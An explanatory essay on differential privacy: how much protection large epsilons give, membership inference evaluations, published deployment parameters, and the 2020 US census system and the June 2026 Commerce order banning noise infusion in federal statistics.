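The case against an epsilon of 8 is that it lets an attacker's odds grow by a factor of up to 2,981, enough to raise a 50% belief to 99.97%. A data holder who promises an epsilon of 8 therefore guarantees people almost no protection.

People who defend larger values of epsilon accept the arithmetic, but argue that real attackers can't learn nearly as much as the bound allows, that the stated epsilon is often higher than the true one, and that noise can protect people even when the proven guarantee is weak.

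### What the attacker knows and wants to know

The limit on odds describes an attacker who knows every record except one. Suppose a clinic publishes how many of 10,000 people carry a gene variant, with Laplace noise at an epsilon of 8. An attacker who knows everyone's result except Alice's can guess hers with 99% accuracy. An attacker who knows only that half the population carries the variant guesses her result correctly 50.4% of the time, because the number of carriers among the other 9,999 people varies by about 50 in either direction.

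The second attacker's ignorance may not last, however. As with the two vote totals, a later count of everyone except Alice would remove it.

How much a given epsilon protects people also depends on the number of possible answers. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives the example of people reporting one of 3,790 emoji by randomised response. In the coin-toss survey, an epsilon of ln 3 gives the true answer 75% of the time. With 3,790 possible answers, the same epsilon gives the true one only 0.08% of the time, and reaching 75% again takes an epsilon of about 9.3. Cyffers concludes that an epsilon most people regard as very high can protect people as well as the coin-toss survey did.

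The comparison makes the emoji survey look more private than it is. An attacker with no idea of somebody's emoji goes from 0.03% to 75% confidence in the right one, while the coins only raise a 50% belief to 75%. If the attacker had already narrowed the choice to two equally likely emoji and the report is one of them, their belief in that emoji rises from 50% to 99.99%.

Still, a large epsilon can prevent an attacker from reconstructing a whole record even when it can't hide a single fact. Suppose Alice's record holds 100 yes-or-no attributes and the attacker considers every combination equally likely. At an epsilon of 8, the attacker's chance of getting one chosen attribute right may be 99.97%, but the chance of getting 20 right together is at most 2,981/2^20, or 0.3%. Cyffers cites similar evidence that attackers can't reconstruct data while epsilon is small compared with the number of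 dimensions. An epsilon of 8 may therefore protect the text of a patient's letter well but do little to hide whether the patient was in the data.

### How much of the number is real

A total epsilon can be large only because the calculation is loose. For 100 counts with the same Gaussian noise, basic composition gave a total epsilon of 57, while the exact calculation gave 4.4. Even an exact epsilon can overstate the risk. With Gaussian noise, an epsilon of 10 and a delta of 10^−5, an attacker who starts from even odds is right at most 84% of the time, compared with the 99.995% that epsilon alone would allow.

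Better accounting does not always lower the total epsilon by much. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Ted works through LinkedIn's reports on which companies are hiring. The published epsilon is 4.8, but each report covers three months and a new one appears every month, so one job change counts in three reports and the total is 14.4. A second series, on job titles, raises it to 28.8. Ted notes that adding epsilons gives a loose bound. But when each epsilon is as large as 4.8, the composition theorems barely improve on the sum, and proving a much lower total would require knowing the exact distribution of the noise.

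Rechecking the calculation can also raise a reported epsilon. A project that shared smart-meter data from the company OhmConnect reported an epsilon of 0.843, which its engineers got by multiplying 6.8 by a sampling rate of 12.4%. That shortcut works only for small epsilons, and the correct formula gives 4.72.

### Low attack scores as evidence

When a large epsilon makes the formal guarantee weak, a data holder can still test the system by attacking it. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) tested four membership inference attacks on models with epsilons from 0.1 to 8. The paper reports that all four did about as well as random guessing, and suggests that even an epsilon of 8 may offer meaningful protection.

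Such a result covers four attacks and is an average over many records. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports that attacks disagree with one another, that their results depend on chance, and that combining them produces stronger attacks. Withstanding any single attack is therefore weak evidence of privacy.

Averages can also hide the complete exposure of one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives the example of a program that publishes 1 if Alice is in the data and 0 if she isn't. In a test over 50,000 records, no attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than 1/50,000, so the program looks almost perfectly private.

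Real models show the same pattern. The three researchers used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 4% of members overall but detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

They then retested five defences that have no mathematical guarantee, using canaries that imitate the most exposed records. One defence trains its final model only on synthetic images. It looked the most private of the five on average records, but the attack detected 72% of its mislabelled canaries. Another defence trains several models on different parts of the data, and the final model learns about each image only from models that were not trained on it. This fails when the data also contains a near-duplicate of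 the image, because a model trained on the mislabelled copy passes the wrong label on through the duplicate. The attack detected 53% of the canaries with duplicates present, compared with 14% without them.

Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and ignored the privacy guarantee. Their two versions had epsilons above 3,000 and above 10^8, far too large for a meaningful guarantee. Yet every defence with accuracy similar to the second version leaked at least 5.5 times as much by their measure. Clipping and noise evidently limit what a model memorises even when epsilon is this large.

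This is the best evidence that training with a large epsilon protects people better than training without differential privacy, but it comes from one image dataset and from attackers who see only the final model. When the researchers pushed DP-SGD to about 92% accuracy, it also failed to protect the most exposed records. If a hospital trains at an epsilon of 3,000, its evidence of protection is a test result that a better attack could overturn.

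*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) examines genomic data and models that several organisations train together without pooling their records. It measures how an attack that combines several signals weakens at three levels of differential privacy. It also notes that audits of differential privacy often still use weak, single-signal attacks, and that attacks not adapted to the defence may understate the worst case.

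### Whether choosing epsilon is the real difficulty

Cyffers argues that the hard part of setting epsilon is estimating privacy risk in context, and that every method faces this problem, not only differential privacy, which critics often fault for it. People who removed names from data also had to judge the risk, and they judged it badly. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans in 1990. Another popular rule, k-anonymity, requires each person to share their visible attributes with at least k − 1 others, but two k-anonymous releases of the same data can together still single people out.

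On this view, a company that rejects differential privacy because its epsilon is 8, and then picks a method with no epsilon, still has a privacy risk but no longer measures it. Cyffers wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who claims to protect data without differential privacy has to justify the claim. At present, researchers have to break each new defence, for little reward, and its promoters may keep promoting it anyway.

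Cyffers also warns against chasing small values, because the easiest way to lower epsilon is to treat less of the data as private. Under label differential privacy, for example, a company that predicts ad clicks treats only the click as private, so its epsilon doesn't cover the browsing history used to predict the click. If the model is accurate, that history reveals what the company says it protects.

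Assumptions about trust can change epsilon just as much. When Google collects new words from its Gboard keyboard, epsilon is 10 if someone can see each phone's report, but 0.32, at a delta of 10^−10, if outsiders see only the combined result. Both figures apply to a single word, and each user may contribute 60 words in 60 days. Even with the smaller figure, basic composition gives an epsilon of about 19 for all 60 words.

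When honest accounting still gives a large epsilon, Cyffers advises first checking whether the bound is tight, then trying other algorithms, such as ones that use random sampling or shuffling. If epsilon stays high with all of them, either the methods aren't good enough yet or the task is to learn exactly what people want to hide. A system whose purpose is to single out individuals can't be made private under any definition.

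This argument is a convincing defence of differential privacy against alternatives that offer no guarantee, but it is less useful for judging how much protection an epsilon of 8 gives. Cyffers would report every guarantee as an epsilon and a delta, arguing that only the order of magnitude matters. But the CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier carries far less risk than randomised response with the same epsilon of 8, so readers also need μ or the full curve.

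### Parameters in real systems

Ted's list collects deployments whose operators have published their parameters.

| System | Epsilon | What it protects | When the budget renews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, app use in Windows (local model) | 1.67 | A user's data for six hours | Every six hours |
| Apple, newly typed words (local model) | 16 | A user's data for a day | Daily |
| Google, Covid-19 mobility reports | 2.64 | A user's data for a day | Daily |
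| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | 0.72 (delta 10^−5) | A user's data for a day | Daily |
| Google, travel statistics for cities | 2 | A user's data for a week | Weekly |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics for marketers | 34.9 (delta 7 × 10^−9) | A user's data, for one analyst | Monthly |
| Israel's health ministry, births in 2014 | 9.98 | One birth | Single dataset |
| Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration, trafficking data | 12 (delta 5.8 × 10^−6) | One victim | Single dataset |

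Ted warns against ranking organisations by these numbers, which don't reflect how sensitive the data are, who can see them or how long the organisation keeps them. A "user" may be a phone, an account or a household, so someone with two accounts may have weaker protection than the table suggests. LinkedIn's limit applies to each analyst separately, so two analysts who pool their results could together reach twice the epsilon.

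Sometimes the unit is missing. Google gave researchers mobility data with an epsilon of 0.66, but the researchers' paper didn't state the unit. After others objected, the authors explained that it was whether one user made a trip between two particular areas in one week. Someone who travels between ten different pairs of areas in a week has a total epsilon of up to 6.6.

OpenDP, a group that develops open-source privacy tools, announced a public database of deployments in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) to make such details easier to find. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed to host it. OpenDP says there are still few guidelines on how to deploy differential privacy, and hopes that best practices will emerge from comparing the choices made in real deployments.

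### Budgets that renew

Under a daily budget, the data holder may use the full epsilon again each day. Earlier results remain public, so the losses add up for anyone whose data appear on more than one day. At an epsilon of 16 a day, basic composition gives 112 after a week and 5,840 after a year. Cyffers uses Apple's system as an example of confusing claims, since Apple advertised an epsilon of 1 while composition made the total far larger. Apple also strips identifiers and shuffles the reports, and Ted expects that accounting for these steps would lower the epsilon for outsiders.

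Exact accounting slows the growth of epsilon but doesn't stop it. Wikimedia tracks its budget with zero-concentrated differential privacy and allows a ρ of 0.015 a day. Over a year this adds up to 5.5, which converts to an epsilon of about 21, compared with 263 from adding the daily epsilons. After ten years, epsilon is about 105. If the noise is Gaussian, an attacker who starts from even odds about whether someone is a daily reader can guess correctly at most 53% of the time after one day and 95% after a year.

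The daily guarantee still helps protect a one-time event, such as a single visit to a page about cancer, but it does little for habits. Suppose an app asks people the same embarrassing question every day, and they randomize each answer with fresh coin tosses at an epsilon of 1.1. After 30 days, someone who guesses a person's true answer by taking the majority of their responses is wrong only about 0.2% of the time.

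A guarantee that covers a longer period does not always protect people better. Ted compares a process with an epsilon of 0.2 for each user's day to another with an epsilon of 3 for each user's month. The first protects any single day better. Over a month, though, its daily epsilons total 6 by simple addition, so the second protects the whole month better. The second's monthly epsilons also add up, reaching 36 after a year.

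The only way to keep the total fixed is to stop renewing the budget, which means adding much more noise to each release. To publish a count every day for ten years at a total epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10^−5, an office would need Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 225, compared with 3.7 for a single day's count. Data holders can at least prevent needless losses. LinkedIn, for example, returns the same noisy answer when someone repeats a query on the same day, and caps the number of queries per month.

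### What NIST asks an evaluator to check

NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody can ever re-identify a person in a database. Differential privacy does not guarantee this at any useful epsilon. Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (NIST, 2025; draft December 2023) is meant to help buyers judge such claims.

Near and colleagues arrange the factors to check in a pyramid and describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. In its slides on the draft, NIST stressed that evaluators must consider every aspect of the guarantee, and named managers, software engineers, policymakers and data scientists as the audience. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) refers to the guidelines for choices that matter besides epsilon, such as the unit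 of privacy and whether people must trust a central curator.

If a vendor claims an epsilon of 1, an evaluator should ask whether that covers a person or a single event, how soon the budget resets, how large delta is, and whether the vendor's staff can see the raw data. An epsilon of 1 per event with a daily reset can protect people less than an epsilon of 8 for everything a person ever contributes.

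Dibia and colleagues interviewed 12 specialists, who gave similar advice. Seven said people often overlook the unit of privacy. One complained that companies say they protect users when they actually protect devices. Eleven welcomed the idea of a standard label, like the nutrition label on food, and ten favoured a short summary for everyone with technical details underneath.

### Explaining epsilon to the public

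Eight of the ten specialists who rated epsilon's importance to the general public thought a label should include it, but studies suggest that the number alone would not help people much. According to Dibia and colleagues' review, Rachel Cummings and colleagues found that written descriptions failed to convey the guarantee to ordinary users. Daniel Franzen and colleagues found that stating the risk in numbers can improve understanding, though people less comfortable with numbers still struggled.

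Aiping Xiong and colleagues found that illustrations and animations, such as diagrams of where the data go, significantly improved people's grasp of the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Metaphors such as a blurred photograph also help, but Farzaneh Karegar and colleagues found they can mislead. A viewer might conclude that the system blurs each person's record, but in the central model the curator holds every record in full and adds noise only to the results.

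Cyffers doubts that users should have to judge epsilon. Many people don't see that 1/10 and 10/100 are equal, and few could say how accurate a medical classifier needs to be, yet researchers still report accuracy. Experts could set epsilon in the same way. Cyffers also speculates that people may find a change in probability more natural than a probability, which would favour epsilon, but knows of no study testing this.

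Two specialists wanted labels to include the results of real attacks, because people find them more concrete than a bound. One of them also feared "privacy theater", since attack results usually describe average records. The five defences that Aerni and colleagues retested would have earned reassuring labels on that basis, and the person whose record was most exposed could not have known about the risk.

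## The US census and the ban on added noise

The 2020 US census is probably the best-known data release with a published epsilon. Its results describe about 331 million people and determine how many House seats each state gets, where states draw voting districts, and how much federal money each area receives, so errors affect many people. But federal law also makes it a crime for the Census Bureau to publish results that identify an individual's answers.

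### Why the Bureau gave up swapping

From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on record swapping, as Desfontaines recounts in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. It exchanged the records of some households, especially ones that stood out locally, with those of similar households elsewhere. The paired households had the same numbers of adults and children, so every block (the smallest census area) kept its true population. The Bureau kept the swapping rate secret, so users couldn't tell how much error it caused.

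After the 2010 census, Census Bureau researchers ran a reconstruction attack on the Bureau's own tables. They treated each block's published counts as equations and solved them to reconstruct each resident's sex, age, race and ethnicity. For 46% of the population, the reconstructed record exactly matched the confidential one. Allowing an error of one year in age raised this to 71%. The researchers then linked the reconstructed records to commercial databases that contain names, and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. They estimated that an attacker with better outside data could identify up to 179 million.

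The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the experiment had no control group. They drew random combinations of age and sex and found that 52.6% matched someone in the block. Guessing that everyone had the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 77.8% of the time. Both guesses would be right for about 41% of people, not far below the Bureau's 46%.

They were right about the headline figure, since in a large block almost any common combination of age and sex will match someone. But guessing the most common race always fails for people of any other race. In 2023, John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, and colleagues found that, with ages grouped into bands, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect in 70% of blocks, where 97 million people lived. In those blocks, the attacker could infer the race and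 ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the local majority, with 95% accuracy.

The Bureau tried several replacements for swapping. Desfontaines says it chose differential privacy because that kept the statistics more useful than the other options that stopped the attack.

### How the 2020 system split its budget

The new system, called TopDown, works from the nation down to the block. At each level it adds whole-number Gaussian noise to a set of tables for every area. The Bureau tracked the total privacy loss in rho, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, which adds up from table to table. For the redistricting data, it allowed a rho of 2.56 for tables about people and 0.07 for tables about housing units. It divided the 2.56 as follows.

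| Level | Share of the budget | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | 0.065 |
| State | 35.1% | 0.899 |
| County | 10.9% | 0.279 |
| Tract | 16.8% | 0.429 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 0.784 |
| Block | 4.0% | 0.103 |

The Bureau then divided each level's share among tables, from a single total to a table with 2,016 cells that combines race, ethnicity, voting age and type of residence. A county's total population received 76% of the county share, a rho of 0.213. In neighbouring datasets here, one person is replaced by another, so the squares of the changes add up to 2 and the noise variance is 1/rho. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.2 people for a county's population and about 1.8 for a block group's.

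Counts for single blocks were less accurate. About 96% of the blocks' small share of the privacy budget went to the most detailed table, where each cell has noise with a standard deviation of 3.2. Most of the 2,016 cells in a block of 20 people are truly zero, and about half of the noisy values are negative. The program searches for nonnegative whole numbers that stay close to the noisy values and add up to the totals for the level above. Replacing negative values with zero would add about 2,500 imaginary people to the block. The search uses no extra privacy budget, but it tends to raise small counts and lower large ones. Some blocks ended up with children but no adults.

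The Bureau published every state's total population and every block's number of housing units without noise, so the guarantee given by epsilon doesn't cover what those exact figures reveal.

The official epsilon for the redistricting data is 19.61 at a delta of 10^−10, made up of 17.14 for the tables about people and 2.47 for those about housing. The Bureau had used 12.2 in a test version in April 2021 and raised it after data users asked for more accuracy. Later tables from the same census used additional privacy budget.

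### What tighter accounting would have changed

The table below gives four values of epsilon for the same noise. The first comes from basic composition across the six levels, and the last comes from treating the noise as continuous.

| Calculation for the tables about people | Epsilon at delta 10^−10 |
|---|---|
| Convert each level's rho to an epsilon, then add | 38.4 |
| Add the rhos, then use the standard conversion | 17.9 |
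| The Bureau's published figure | 17.14 |
| Exact calculation | 16.5 |

If the Bureau had used the first method and still wanted an epsilon of 17.14, it would have needed about 2.2 times as much noise. The standard deviation of the noise added to a county's population count would have been 4.7 people instead of 2.2.

The Bureau had avoided most of this loss, but it asked researchers whether they could prove a stronger guarantee for the same release. Buxin Su, Weijie Su and Chendi Wang did so in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think* (2024). They followed the trade-off curve through the composition of the noisy tables instead of converting from rho. Using a finer hierarchy with eight levels, they found that the Bureau could have reduced the noise variance by 15.08% to 24.82%, depending on the level, with nearly the same guarantee. With the noise unchanged,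 epsilon is about 8.5% to 13.8% lower at each level. They also showed that less noise would reduce distortion in a study of education and earnings.

These gains look large partly because of the comparison. An exact calculation improves on the standard conversion from rho by about that much, but the Bureau's 17.14 already comes from a sharper conversion, and the exact figure is only 4% lower. The Bureau lost more by adding the epsilons of the two files. Adding their rhos first and then calculating epsilon exactly gives a total of 16.7 instead of 19.61. The Bureau could also have kept 19.61 and used noise with 23% less variance. This would have reduced the standard deviation for a county from 2.2 people to 1.9, but it wouldn't have satisfied people who objected to the noise in small blocks.

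Tight accounting matters more for judging the risk. Taken alone, an epsilon of 19.61 would allow an attacker who starts from even odds to be wrong only three times in a billion. The exact curve for the two files limits the attacker to being right 87% of the time, even if they know every other record and see every noisy table. The limit is lower for some questions, such as which of two blocks in the same block group someone lives in. Apart from the housing data, only the block tables about people can help answer that, and their rho of 0.103 limits the attacker to being right 59% of the time.

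### The order of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the Census Bureau, banned this kind of protection. The order, DAO 216-26, is the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). It covers all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) release, and sets an order of priority for protecting them:

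1. Coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges, is the preferred method.
2. Suppression, which means withholding values, is a last resort for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or where it would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.
3. Noise infusion, which means adding random values to data, is forbidden for every product.

The order doesn't apply to data that the two agencies share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics under certain laws, or to commissioned products that use no legally protected data. It also must be read as consistent with the law, so the confidentiality rules still apply.

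The ban covers record swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, so the Bureau can't go back to its 2010 method. Researchers who publish under their own names may still use noise if they add a disclaimer.

Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that probabilistic rounding remains available outside the 2030 census if a review committee approves it for the product. This method rounds a number up or down at random, but this randomness is not enough for differential privacy. Suppose an office rounds to multiples of 3, so that a 6 stays 6 and a 7 becomes 9 a third of the time. A published 9 then rules out a true count of 6, so delta is at least 1/3 for any epsilon.

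### The case for the ban

The department says it wants accurate and objective information. The Bureau says that noise raised concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told statisticians in August 2026 that under the order it will publish "more or less what it's collected". Officials also argued that users can see coarsening and suppression and allow for them. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports the same argument from supporters, who find the older methods easier to understand.

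Some of this criticism is fair. The block tables contained impossible households, and the Bureau's decision to raise epsilon from 12.2 to 19.61 was not purely technical, because it meant weighing accuracy against risk. Nick Hart, who heads the nonprofit Data Foundation, told the same meeting that epsilon is a policy choice disguised as a statistical one.

Lack of transparency is a weaker argument against the 2020 system. The Bureau published the distribution of its noise and the budget for every table, whereas it had previously kept the swapping rate secret. Desfontaines suggests people grew angry partly because they could no longer ignore the errors. Coarsening also causes errors. Rounding to the nearest 10 gives an error with a standard deviation of 2.9, which is larger than that of the noise in a county's population in 2020.

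### The case against it

The confidentiality law still applies, so the agencies must provide the same protection with fewer tools. Nathan Goldschlag, who worked at the Census Bureau for almost 17 years and is now at the Economic Innovation Group, expects them to publish less. He gives the example of County Business Patterns, which counts businesses and their employees by industry and county. For years the Bureau multiplied each employer's number of employees by a random factor close to 1. In a county with 20 breweries, the errors mostly cancel out, so the Bureau could publish a useful total. Without noise, it might publish brewery employment only for whole states.

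Goldschlag also wants more precise data and thinks the agencies have often been too cautious. But he argues that banning a method won't make them less cautious unless the law or their habits change too.

The redistricting tables are the hardest case because states need them for small areas. Abowd and colleagues tested the alternatives. Record swapping set to match the accuracy of the 2020 system failed to protect people, and even suppression that only partly stopped reconstruction made the data unusable for drawing districts under the Voting Rights Act. Coarse tables alone don't solve the problem, because the Bureau's attack on the 2010 census used only published totals.

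Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers co-signed, extends Goldschlag's example to show how several coarse totals can reveal a single business. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. A separate figure for any of the four would expose one business, so the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two. Suppose they are these:

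| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both beer businesses in North Bend | 17 |
| Both beer businesses in South Bend | 28 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both bottlers | 13 |
| Both publicly owned businesses | 20 |

The two breweries have 32 employees and the two publicly owned businesses have 20. The sum, 52, counts the North Bend brewery twice and the South Bend brewery and bottler once each. The two South Bend businesses have 28 employees together, so the North Bend brewery has (52 − 28) / 2 = 12. The North Bend bottler therefore has 5, the South Bend brewery 20 and the South Bend bottler 8.

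Leaving out the fifth total isn't enough. An outsider could then say only that the North Bend brewery has between 4 and 17 employees, but each of the four owners knows one of the numbers and can calculate the other three. Rounding all five totals to the nearest 5 helps a little, because the totals then show only that the brewery has between 7 and 13 employees. Each further table can narrow the range, and coarsening has no composition theorem that the Bureau could use to decide when to stop. According to Hart, officials have not yet said what method will replace formal privacy accounting.

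Dwork and the co-signers also call the order political. They quote an explainer in which the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, complains that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status even if the census asked about it. They point out that the law requires the Bureau to keep that information confidential. Hardy (2026) says in *Counted* that the budget office is reviewing a citizenship question for 2030. If the Bureau published the answers for small areas without adequate protection, an attack like the one on the 2010 tables could reveal which residents aren't citizens.

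### Where things stand in December 2026

The Bureau has not discontinued any product, but it has to redesign several. Officials conceded in August that the rule will make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). The Bureau can withhold data without discontinuing a product by publishing the same table in less detail.

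| Product | Plan |
|---|---|
| 2020 census and other published data | No change |
| American Community Survey, a large yearly survey | Gradual change, with the first fully compliant five-year file in 2029 |
| County Business Patterns | The Bureau is looking for alternatives to noise |
| Job and earnings data built from state records | Noise continues until states revise the agreements that require it |
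| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| 2030 census | Demonstration data in mid-2027, or somewhat later |

The Census Bureau says it is trying to keep delays short, especially for high-priority data. Smaller places and groups will probably lose the most data. Wang (2026) reports in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that the data for redistricting may shrink. In *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) expects researchers to have less of the survey data they use to study health policy.

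BEA had studied noise infusion and was about to adopt it when the order arrived. It switched to grouping and rounding, which it says lets it publish more data while protecting the companies it surveys. That may be true compared with its earlier method, but it doesn't show how much more data BEA could have published by adding noise.

No court has ruled on whether the census may use differential privacy. In 2021 federal judges refused Alabama's request to block the 2020 system, and the state later dropped its case. In September 2025, Republican groups in Florida sued over both differential privacy and imputation, in which the Bureau fills in people it couldn't reach (Loyola Law School, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*). The court dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. Their new complaint challenged only imputation. The U.S. District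 Court for the Middle District of Florida permanently dismissed it in July because the plaintiffs had shown no injury that a court could remedy and had again sued too late (*University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce*, 2026).

The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court, where the case was still pending in late November. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the justices to uphold the dismissal. The questions it presents concern only imputation, so a win for the plaintiffs would not settle whether added noise is legal.

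The main response in Congress has been a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren asking the agencies what technical evidence supported the order and whether they had consulted enough experts. The order doesn't depend on new legislation, and a later Secretary of Commerce could withdraw it.

The demonstration data planned for 2027 will be the first large test of the new policy. The Bureau will ask for public comments on them and decide in 2028 how to handle the 2030 census. Outside researchers will be able to run reconstruction attacks on the new tables, as the Bureau did on those from 2010.
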